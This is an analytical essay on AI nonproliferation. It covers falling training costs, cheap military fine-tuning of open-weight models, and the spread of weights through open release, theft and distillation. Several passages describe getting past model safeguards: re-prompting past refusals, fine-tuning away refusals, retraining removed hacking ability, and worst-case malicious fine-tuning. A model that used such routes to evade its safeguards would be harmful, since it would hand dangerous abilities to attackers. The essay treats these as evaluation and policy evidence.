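A government worried about a particular danger cares less about who leads. It wants to know when other people will be able to train a model that is as capable as the dangerous one. If better methods and data divide the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, then

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the compute needed today and C(t) is the compute needed after t years. Take an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. At g = 3 it needs 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three years. At g = 6 it needs 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23.

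We can convert this to dollars using Denain and Wu's figures. They take a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, assume pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of that, and price the chip at $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 35% and $2, a chip does about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 80 million chip-hours and costs $160 million.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Compute needed after three years | Cost of renting the chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
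|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 10^26 FLOP | $160 million | 9 years |
| 2x | 1.3 × 10^25 | $20 million | 14 months |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^24 | $6 million | 4 months |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^23 | $740,000 | 15 days |
| 10x | 10^23 | $160,000 | 3 days |
| 60x | 4.6 × 10^20 | $740 | 22 minutes |

These costs assume that chip prices don't fall, and they are for one successful run, without staff, data or failed attempts. They would more than double at the low end of the assumed efficiency. Even so, at 3x a year, an ability that only a giant company can afford today would be within reach of a medium-sized company in three years.

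Every row of the table except the first has some support in the literature. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x a year from the falling price of using open models, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the cost of running models, not training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute anyone has used to match each level of ability, and its preferred estimate, which rests on subjective weights, is about 60x. The table shows that after three years at that rate, anyone could train the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP model for the price of a cheap laptop. The rate may describe the first few months after a breakthrough, but it is hard to believe as a lasting trend.

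In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho collects estimates of progress in pretraining that range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The rate is hard to estimate because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and models soon reach the top of any test that could measure progress over many years. Some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Parker Whitfill has argued that an earlier estimate of Ho's might be up to nine times too fast, because it treated all developers as equally good at any given date.

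Another problem is that "progress" can mean two things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability from the rise in ability for a fixed amount of compute. The formula requires the fall in compute, but much of the measured progress may be something else.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9x. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

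Most of the missing gain came from improvements that help large runs more than small ones. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In the experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer in 2017, and developers had simply made their training runs larger. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown every year, and a researcher who measured progress against the LSTM would have recorded a steady gain. But repeating a 2018 model in 2023 would have needed exactly as much compute as in 2018, so g would have been 1 for anyone who wanted to do that. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that progress has favoured developers with a lot of compute over small ones.

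Ho points out that none of the study's experiments went above about 10^18 FLOP, though its conclusions extend to 10^23. The study also leaves out most of the gains from better data, which he suspects account for the bulk of recent progress. Some abilities clearly take less training compute than they used to. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, after about the same amount of training compute. From comparisons like this, Ho estimates an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. That range seems the safest for planning because it comes from models that people have actually trained and doesn't depend on a baseline from before 2017.

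Some of the apparent saving in training compute depends on someone else having already done a larger training run. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original BERT model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but only because Google had already trained BERT.

With uranium, engineers have cut the price of a unit of separative work, but a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium still takes about 193 of those units. In AI the number of units falls as well, as if the 193 became 64 after one year and 21 after two. A limit on compute therefore buys time. If an ability needs C0 today and a control stops an unlicensed developer from using more than L, the developer has to wait

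t = ln(C0 / L) / ln(g)

years. For an ability at 10^26 FLOP and a limit of 10^24, that is 6.6 years at 2x a year, 4.2 years at 3x and 2.6 years at 6x. Sastry and colleagues accept this consequence. They suggest that compute controls may affect when an ability spreads and not whether it does, and that society would have to use the time to prepare.

A limit meant to prevent access to a particular ability would also have to fall by a factor of g every year. Official thresholds tend to move in the other direction. The executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and that President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and Belfield describes such thresholds as intended to rise so that they keep covering only a few frontier systems. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would soon cover many models. The first model that Epoch AI put above it was xAI's Grok-3,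 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A single threshold therefore won't both single out the leading systems and track a fixed danger for long.

### Weapons that never needed a frontier model

Many military uses of AI need neither a frontier model nor a cheaper copy of one. Gupta and Reddie report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's forces widely use models with millions of parameters (weights), about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. The paper's other example is Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to find the radars and missile equipment on US and allied destroyers.

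Small models suit this work because the task is narrow. A system that picks out a vehicle or a radar from a camera image doesn't need broad knowledge or the ability to write, and it has to run on hardware that a drone can carry. The builder needs a good set of labelled pictures of the target, a drone or missile to put the model in, and enough testing to trust it. None of these involves large-scale pretraining, so the builder doesn't have to get around a chokepoint there.

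Ukraine's models are the stronger example because they are in use. That is good evidence that armed forces find such systems worth having, though it doesn't establish how often the models hit the right target. A dataset like Zhousidun shows that someone wanted a ship-targeting model, but not that the model works at sea, in bad weather or against a crew trying to hide its equipment.

Defenders of compute controls can reply that target recognition was never their main worry. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with AI that could attack critical infrastructure or help someone engineer a biological weapon. Those tasks, like planning a military campaign, require broad knowledge and long chains of reasoning. If only large models can do them, compute still matters for the most dangerous uses.

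Some test results support the reply. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, those models lost some abilities much faster than others. The table gives three of the results Epoch AI compares. MATH is a set of mathematics problems, AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
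| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model can do most of the ordinary mathematics, but on the science questions it scores not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same broad range of abilities. The tests suggest that a tiny model is a poor substitute where the work needs wide knowledge, but none of them measures hacking or military planning, so they support the reply only by analogy.

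A weapon-maker who needs a large model can use a copy of one that somebody else trained, and it doesn't have to be the best model. According to AI Frontiers, even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A two-year-old model may therefore be nearly useless to a state for cyber operations against a well-equipped rival, because the rival's defences have since improved. The same model may be adequate for a terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen. Once a model is old enough for others to reproduce cheaply, controls on frontier compute do more to hinder the state than the terrorists.

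Gupta and Reddie conclude that governments should test what a system can do and look at how people use it, because a compute threshold excludes small harmful systems and includes large harmless ones. Their argument is persuasive for targeting systems, but training compute is still a useful warning sign of broad scientific and cyber ability in new models, since a regulator can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

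### Whether AI has anything like plutonium

An article in AI Frontiers raises the more basic objection that AI has no input suppliers can withhold as they can fissile material. Compute comes closest, but people smuggle chips, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and other countries will eventually learn to make them. An export cartel works only while its members control something that buyers can't get elsewhere. Chip controls therefore give the exporting country only a head start.

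The objection oversimplifies the nuclear case. It attributes control to scarce and geographically concentrated raw materials, but plutonium and highly enriched uranium are manufactured, and the obstacle is acquiring a plant that can make them. More than a dozen countries have developed centrifuges with modest means. Nuclear suppliers have also lost control of drawings and equipment, but nobody concludes from this that fissile material can't be controlled.

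It also treats every smuggled chip as equally important. A developer with 1,000 smuggled H100s would need about 28 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and one with 10,000 would need nearly three. But 1,000 could finish a training run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in four months. Moderate smuggling therefore does little to weaken a control on the largest runs, but it defeats a control on models a few years behind them.

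The number of chips in ordinary use gives the objection stronger support. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A regulator can visit all of the few civilian owners of fissile material, but chips have a great many owners, and any large one could in principle lend or rent them out for training. Belfield also concedes that the case for his proposed institutions would be much weaker if developers learned to spread one training run over many sites, or if algorithms improved enough.

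Knowledge is even harder to contain. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas in AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. After obtaining a bomb design, the Soviet Union still had years of work to do on fissile material, whereas a leak of a better training method immediately reduces the number of chips the recipient needs.

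Building the best model requires a very large number of advanced chips in one developer's hands, and other developers can be denied that many. Denying them the chips only delays them from matching the ability of earlier models, and it doesn't prevent anyone from building a targeting model that runs on a Jetson, which never required so many chips. How long developers can be kept from the frontier depends mostly on China's chip industry. Ho expects export controls and the difficulty of expanding domestic production to hold Chinese developers back for another two or three years, but he is much less certain about what happens after that.

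## What it costs to adapt a trained model to military use

A military that downloads an open-weight model can skip pretraining and pay only for the further training that adapts the model to its own work. This training costs very little, mainly because it uses far less text than pretraining.

### Why further training is cheap

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the network takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. So

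C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.) Adaptation leaves N unchanged, so the saving comes from D. Training an existing model on another 100 million tokens takes 360,000 times less compute than pretraining it on 36 trillion.

Low-rank fine-tuning saves in a different way. A network stores its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16,777,216 parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin ones, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

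W_new = W + B × A

At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the original matrix. The method works if the change a new task requires is simple enough to fit into these two matrices.

Freezing the model's parameters and training only thin matrices saves more memory than compute. Every token still passes through the whole model, so compute falls by only about a third. But ordinary fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 130 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Frozen parameters need about 2 bytes each, so the same model takes 16 gigabytes plus a little for the thin matrices, which fits on a single high-end graphics card.

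### SALUTE: a defence model for 166 chip-hours

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence model in enough detail to estimate its cost. The researchers work at two South Korean universities and Hanwha Systems, a defence company that provided 96% of the funding. They didn't use low-rank fine-tuning, which would have cost less.

They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with about 8.2 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba pretrained every model in the family on 36 trillion tokens and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. A South Korean defence company could therefore pay to train a Chinese model further on American military doctrine without asking the Chinese or American government.

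Park and colleagues collected 8,119 public documents, mostly doctrine (official guidance on how forces should operate) and regulations from the US armed services. They removed duplicates and the 15% of passages that a scoring model rated lowest, which left about 107 million tokens. Training had three stages. In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict the text of these documents. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to answer questions, using examples drawn from doctrine and ten years of official defence news. Preference training taught it to favour the better answer in pairs where one was good and the other deliberately flawed.

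| Stage | Defence data | General data mixed in | B200 GPU-hours | Multiple-choice score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 72.0% |
| Continued pretraining | 107 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 4 | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (two rounds) | 255,000 examples | 939,000 examples, then 100,000 | 102 | 85.1% |
| Preference training | 19,000 pairs | 273,000 pairs | 60 | 86.0% |

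The B200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. If the chips achieved 40% of that, the adaptation took

166 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP

and pretraining the base model took

6 × 8.2 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The adaptation used about 1/3,300 of the compute used to pretrain the base model. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, the chips would cost $830 for the adaptation and about $2.7 million for pretraining.

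The estimate for the adaptation is probably too high. By the formula, continued pretraining on about 117 million tokens should take 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP, but four chip-hours at 40% utilization would be 1.3 × 10^19. The chips seem to have run at less than half the assumed rate during this stage. If they did so throughout, the adaptation's share falls to about one part in 7,000.

Most of the chip time went to non-military material. General examples made up 79% of the first round of fine-tuning and 93% of the preference pairs. Park and colleagues included them to keep the model from losing ordinary abilities while it learned military ones. When they left the general examples out of the fine-tuning, the model averaged 56.0 on general tests instead of 61.7. A builder who cared only about military questions could have used less chip time.

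### How good the adapted model is

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version | 77.3% | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with document search, no extra training | 80.9% | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| SALUTE | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 |

The adapted model gave half as many wrong multiple-choice answers as the base model and beat a model from the same family with nearly four times as many parameters. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, still did much better.

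The rise from 72.0% to 86.0% overstates the effect of the military training because Qwen3-8B-Base had not been trained to answer questions. Alibaba's own finished version, which anyone could download, already scored 77.3%, so the gain over it was about nine points. Letting that version search the documents raised its score by almost four points without further training, but increased the time per answer from 0.4 seconds to about four.

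The test may also favour the adapted model. Qwen3-30B generated both the training and test questions, from different passages, so the SALUTE model was trained on questions of the same style. GPT-5 then filtered the test questions for quality, which may have helped its own score. Five people from a defence company checked 400 of the questions and accepted all of them. Their check supports the test's factual accuracy, but it can't rule out an advantage from familiar wording.

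A bigger limit is that the test covers public, English-language and mostly American doctrine and news. One question is about the purpose of preventive maintenance on army equipment. A model can answer that correctly and still be useless for planning an attack. Park and colleagues say they don't intend their model for operations.

*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing operational decisions, using 136 scenarios to check whether a model's choices comply with the law of war. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, large open-weight models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small models scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status. None of the three had military training, and each had fewer than half as many parameters as the SALUTE model, so doctrine training might improve such scores.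 But a high score on a doctrine quiz is not enough to show that a model would make good decisions in combat.

### What the chip bill leaves out

The 166 hours cover only the runs that led to the final model. Park and colleagues also trained at least seven variants to see what happened when they skipped a stage, dropped the general data or filtered the documents differently. Even if all their experiments together took ten times as long as the final model, the chip time would have cost about $8,300 at the same assumed price.

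They also used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, to grade passages, write the questions and compose the 255,000 answers. It uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, and producing text takes two operations per parameter, compared with six for training. If each answer involved reading and writing 3,000 tokens, all the answers together took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1% of the training compute. Creating Qwen3-30B was the larger expense, and Alibaba had already paid for that.

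Staff cost far more than chips. The team behind CamoGPT, the US Army's own chatbot, had three active-duty members and five contractors, according to the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. If each person costs $150,000 a year, the team's annual cost is $1.2 million, over a thousand times the chip rental for SALUTE. A single fine-tuning project would take less staff time, because the CamoGPT team builds and maintains a whole product, but a government deciding whether it can afford to adapt a model should still estimate staff costs first.

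### EdgeRunner and the US Army

EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds AI for armed forces, reports similar success with a larger base model. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers that other language models had written from military documents and websites. One model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers about it, and another graded the results, repairing some and discarding others.

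FitzGerald and colleagues don't report how much compute they used, but their settings suggest an upper limit. The base model uses about 3.6 billion parameters for each token, the final run went through the data ten times, and each training sequence was 4,096 tokens long. If every record had filled its sequence, the run would have taken about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than three times the estimate for SALUTE. Most records were probably much shorter.

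The company made more than 40 fine-tuning runs, and some went badly. Two of the runs differed only in that the second changed the weights ten times as much at each step. On a general military test, the first run made 13% more errors than the final model, and the second made 128% more. Fine-tuning can easily damage a model, but each run costs so little that a team can afford to find the right settings by trial and error.

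FitzGerald and colleagues compared the resulting model with GPT-5 on four military tests. Both models can be set to reason more or less before answering, so the comparison covered three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows which model did better wherever the difference was statistically significant.

| Reasoning effort | Combat arms (180 questions) | Combat medic (446) | Cyber operations (142) | General military (5,000) |
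|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tie | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Medium | Tie | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner |
| High | EdgeRunner | GPT-5 | Tie | EdgeRunner |

A tie here means only that the test couldn't separate the two models, though FitzGerald and colleagues describe it as parity. At medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on the combat medic test, which still counted as a tie. On the 5,000-question test, which is the most informative, EdgeRunner's model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort. These are EdgeRunner's claims about its own product. The company keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, though members of the US military and civil servants can ask to audit them.

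The small model can run on a laptop, a practical advantage that the scores don't measure. FitzGerald and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b ran at 95 tokens a second on a powerful laptop and 23 on a light one. A unit can therefore use it with classified data, or after losing its connection to a distant data centre.

Armed forces have also adapted open models themselves. In 2024 a US Army project, TRACLM, trained open-source models on unclassified Army documents. In August 2026, EdgeRunner AI and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a newer model they had fine-tuned on Army data for use on computers with no outside connection. EdgeRunner AI's announcement, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, claims that the model reduced errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests. It names neither the base model nor the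 model used for comparison, so the figure is hard to interpret.

EdgeRunner-Camo was trained on soldiers' conversations with CamoGPT, which the Army center had been developing since 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), citing The Defense Post, reports that the developers drew on 1.4 million conversations containing 17.7 million messages. They removed personal information, questions unrelated to military work and questions that needed outside tools. A rival can download the same kind of base model but not this record of what American soldiers ask, though any army that gives its soldiers a chatbot will collect a similar record.

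The U.S. Army wants fine-tuning to become routine. Its new command-and-control system is meant to let soldiers as well as model developers fine-tune models, according to the Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

### Redirecting an ability and adding one

These low costs are for redirecting abilities the base model already had. Qwen3-8B could already read a technical passage, follow an argument and write a clear paragraph. Training on doctrine taught it new terms and facts and gave it practice in using them. But if a model can't carry out a long scientific investigation, training it on a few hundred thousand questions about the subject won't add that ability.

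The general tests support this distinction. After all three stages, the SALUTE model's score went from 85.7% to 86.4% on school mathematics, from 41.7% to 42.2% on graduate-level science, and from 76.9% to 75.4% on a broad test of knowledge. EdgeRunner's model showed no significant change from its base in 17 of 18 general comparisons and did worse in the other. Both models improved on military questions without noticeable gains on the general tests.

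FitzGerald and colleagues also tried adding worked reasoning, written by a larger OpenAI model, to their training data, but the results got worse every time. They suggest that the simplest data worked best because their goal was to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning.

Frontier developers use reinforcement learning to build new abilities, but with far more compute than these projects had. The model also has to produce a good answer sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Further training may make a model reliable at a type of problem it solves once in twenty attempts, but if it fails all ten thousand attempts, the builder probably needs a better base model.

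Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it surpassed other open-weight models only slightly, if at all.

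OpenAI had an interest in this result, which contributed to its decision to release the model. But few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at training its own models, so its failure to outperform o3 is meaningful evidence about this base model in 2025. The result doesn't set a limit for later models, because a stronger open-weight model gives the same attacker a higher starting point for the same money. A government therefore has to repeat the test for each important release.

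Training a civilian model to stop refusing military questions is a simpler case of redirection. The model may be able to answer but decline because the request looks harmful, so this training can make a great deal of existing ability available without adding any. On *WARBENCH*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the small open-weight Qwen3.5-4B. FitzGerald and colleagues were preparing to test their own models for refusals because a soldier may have a lawful reason to ask a question when a member of the public doesn't.

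The cost of fine-tuning is a poor measure of danger, because a few hundred dollars of chip time may produce a harmless tutor on military doctrine or unlock a dangerous ability, depending on what the base model could already do. A regulator learns more from testing the base model, including versions fine-tuned to bring out its dangerous abilities, than from adding up what users spend on fine-tuning.

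### Cheap last steps in uranium and AI

The last step takes a small share of the effort for uranium too. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 2% of the total separative work, while SALUTE's adaptation took about 0.03% of the compute used to train its base model. In both cases, most of the effort went into a product that has civilian uses or is a step towards one that does.

But enrichment uses up its starting material, whereas training a copy leaves the original intact. Qwen3-8B-Base was exactly the same after Park and colleagues had trained their copy. If pretraining costs P and each adaptation costs A, then n adapted models cost

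P + n × A

in total, or P/n + A each. With the figures for SALUTE, a single adapted model represents 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a thousand groups adapt the same base model, the average falls to about 2.3 × 10^21, and with a million groups it is almost entirely the cost of the adaptation. The millionth kilogram of bomb-grade uranium would still take as much separative work as the first.

The last step also requires different equipment for uranium than for AI. A state with uranium enriched to 60% still needs centrifuges to finish enriching it, and suppliers restrict their sale. Park and colleagues used two chips for about 53 hours and three chips for another 20 hours to adapt a model. A cloud company that rented out those chips would have little reason to notice the job among those of its ordinary customers.

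## How trained weights reach those who did not train them

A file of weights can be in thousands of places at once and isn't used up when the model runs, unlike a kilogram of highly enriched uranium, which is in one place at a time and is used up by a bomb. Sastry and colleagues call trained models "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. Anyone who has a copy can make more for the price of the storage, and the developer can't recall those copies.

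Even the largest open-weight models are easy to move. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary external hard drive and take less than 40 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

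### Why material accounting misses a copy

Nuclear accounting can detect a theft because a stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves a gap between the records and the measured stock. If a thief copies a developer's only file of weights, the original stays in place, so an inventory would show no gap, however precise the measurement.

A developer can make its weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. The limit works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. At about four bytes per token, a connection that carries one megabyte a second can deliver 250,000 tokens of text a second, but a 2.8-terabyte file of weights would take 32 days. A thief also needs nearly all of the file, since half a model is close to useless.

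The limit gives guards time to notice a theft, but it protects only the files behind it. One unnoticed copy of the weights can supply any number of users, whereas a significant quantity of diverted plutonium is enough for about one bomb.

### Open release

Weights spread most simply when the developer publishes them. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model as the company's flagship. In the company's own tests, it scored 65.7% on a coding benchmark, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, with extra conditions for large businesses.

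Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, including those of Z.ai and DeepSeek. An exception is Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

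Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated samplings of the benchmark scores. If its estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

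*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability. For the paper, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer of them.

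Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for hacking, from October 2026. The table puts the results together.

| Source and measure | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
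| AISI, hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and a lag counted from release dates leaves out the time they kept a model to themselves. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, adds that standard tests run models in a simple setup instead of in the coding tools that developers train them to use.

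The lag also isn't fixed. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in two closed models, and warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. The Decoder reports that a later joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at offensive hacking but was far behind the leading American models.

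A model half a year behind the leading models can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Developers decide whether to release weights openly, so the main limit on open release is their own caution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot AI removed hacking data before releasing the weights. By the company's figures, the published model solved 81% of a set of hacking problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The removal doubled the failure rate but left most of the ability in place. Someone with suitable data might also train some of the lost ability back in.

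Mistral warns that safeguards running on its own servers don't come with the published weights, so anyone who hosts the model has to supply their own. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Hardware slows ordinary users more. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about sixteen B200 chips just to hold it in memory. Renting them at $5 an hour each would cost $80 an hour. Many hobbyists can't afford that, but most companies and any army can. This barrier also shrinks over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

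### Theft

Attackers can steal weights that a developer keeps private. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, provides a scale for judging a developer's defences against theft. A developer at a given level can probably stop the attackers listed for that level and for those below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's rough upper budget for the attack |
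|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND thought that level 5 was beyond what any developer could then achieve and would probably need help from national security agencies.

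Developers have made only limited claims about how well they protect weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security measures were meant to stop most attackers other than states. These measures included requiring two people to approve access to weights. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. Its aim is therefore near RAND's level 3, though that level also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets and recommends higher ones for models that could automate more AI research. Targets are weaker evidence of security than successful defences, and outsiders can't easily check either because publishing security details would help attackers.

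The best-known leaks needed little skill. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the company had shared for early testing. Both cases show that every person who receives a copy is another possible source of a leak, but they are little evidence of how a frontier developer would fare against an intelligence service.

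Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat protecting weights as part of nonproliferation. They regard patching known weaknesses in a developer's computers as a manageable technical problem, but think it is much harder to guard against insiders, prevent leaks by people who believe the weights should be public, and keep security from slowing the work. A company that serves millions of customers also has to run copies of its model in many data centres, each of which needs the same protection.

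Stolen weights are more useful than stolen centrifuge drawings, which Iran took almost two decades to turn into a complete centrifuge cascade. Someone who steals weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. But the thief gets only one version and must steal again to keep up with the developer.

### Distillation

A developer that wants to distil a stronger "teacher" model into its own "student" can collect the training data by asking the teacher questions. If x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces

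loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also copy the probabilities the teacher gave to every other possible token, which contain more information. An outside customer usually sees only text.

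Distillation doesn't transfer weights, so the student's developer still needs its own base model and chips. The student learns the teacher's way of answering the kinds of questions in the data, and if the answers include the teacher's reasoning, it can also learn how to work through a problem. It doesn't receive knowledge that the teacher never expressed. A teacher that reliably refuses to help with a dangerous task can't directly teach it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at hacking. A thief who takes the weights gets all of the model's knowledge and abilities, including abilities the developer has trained it not to show.

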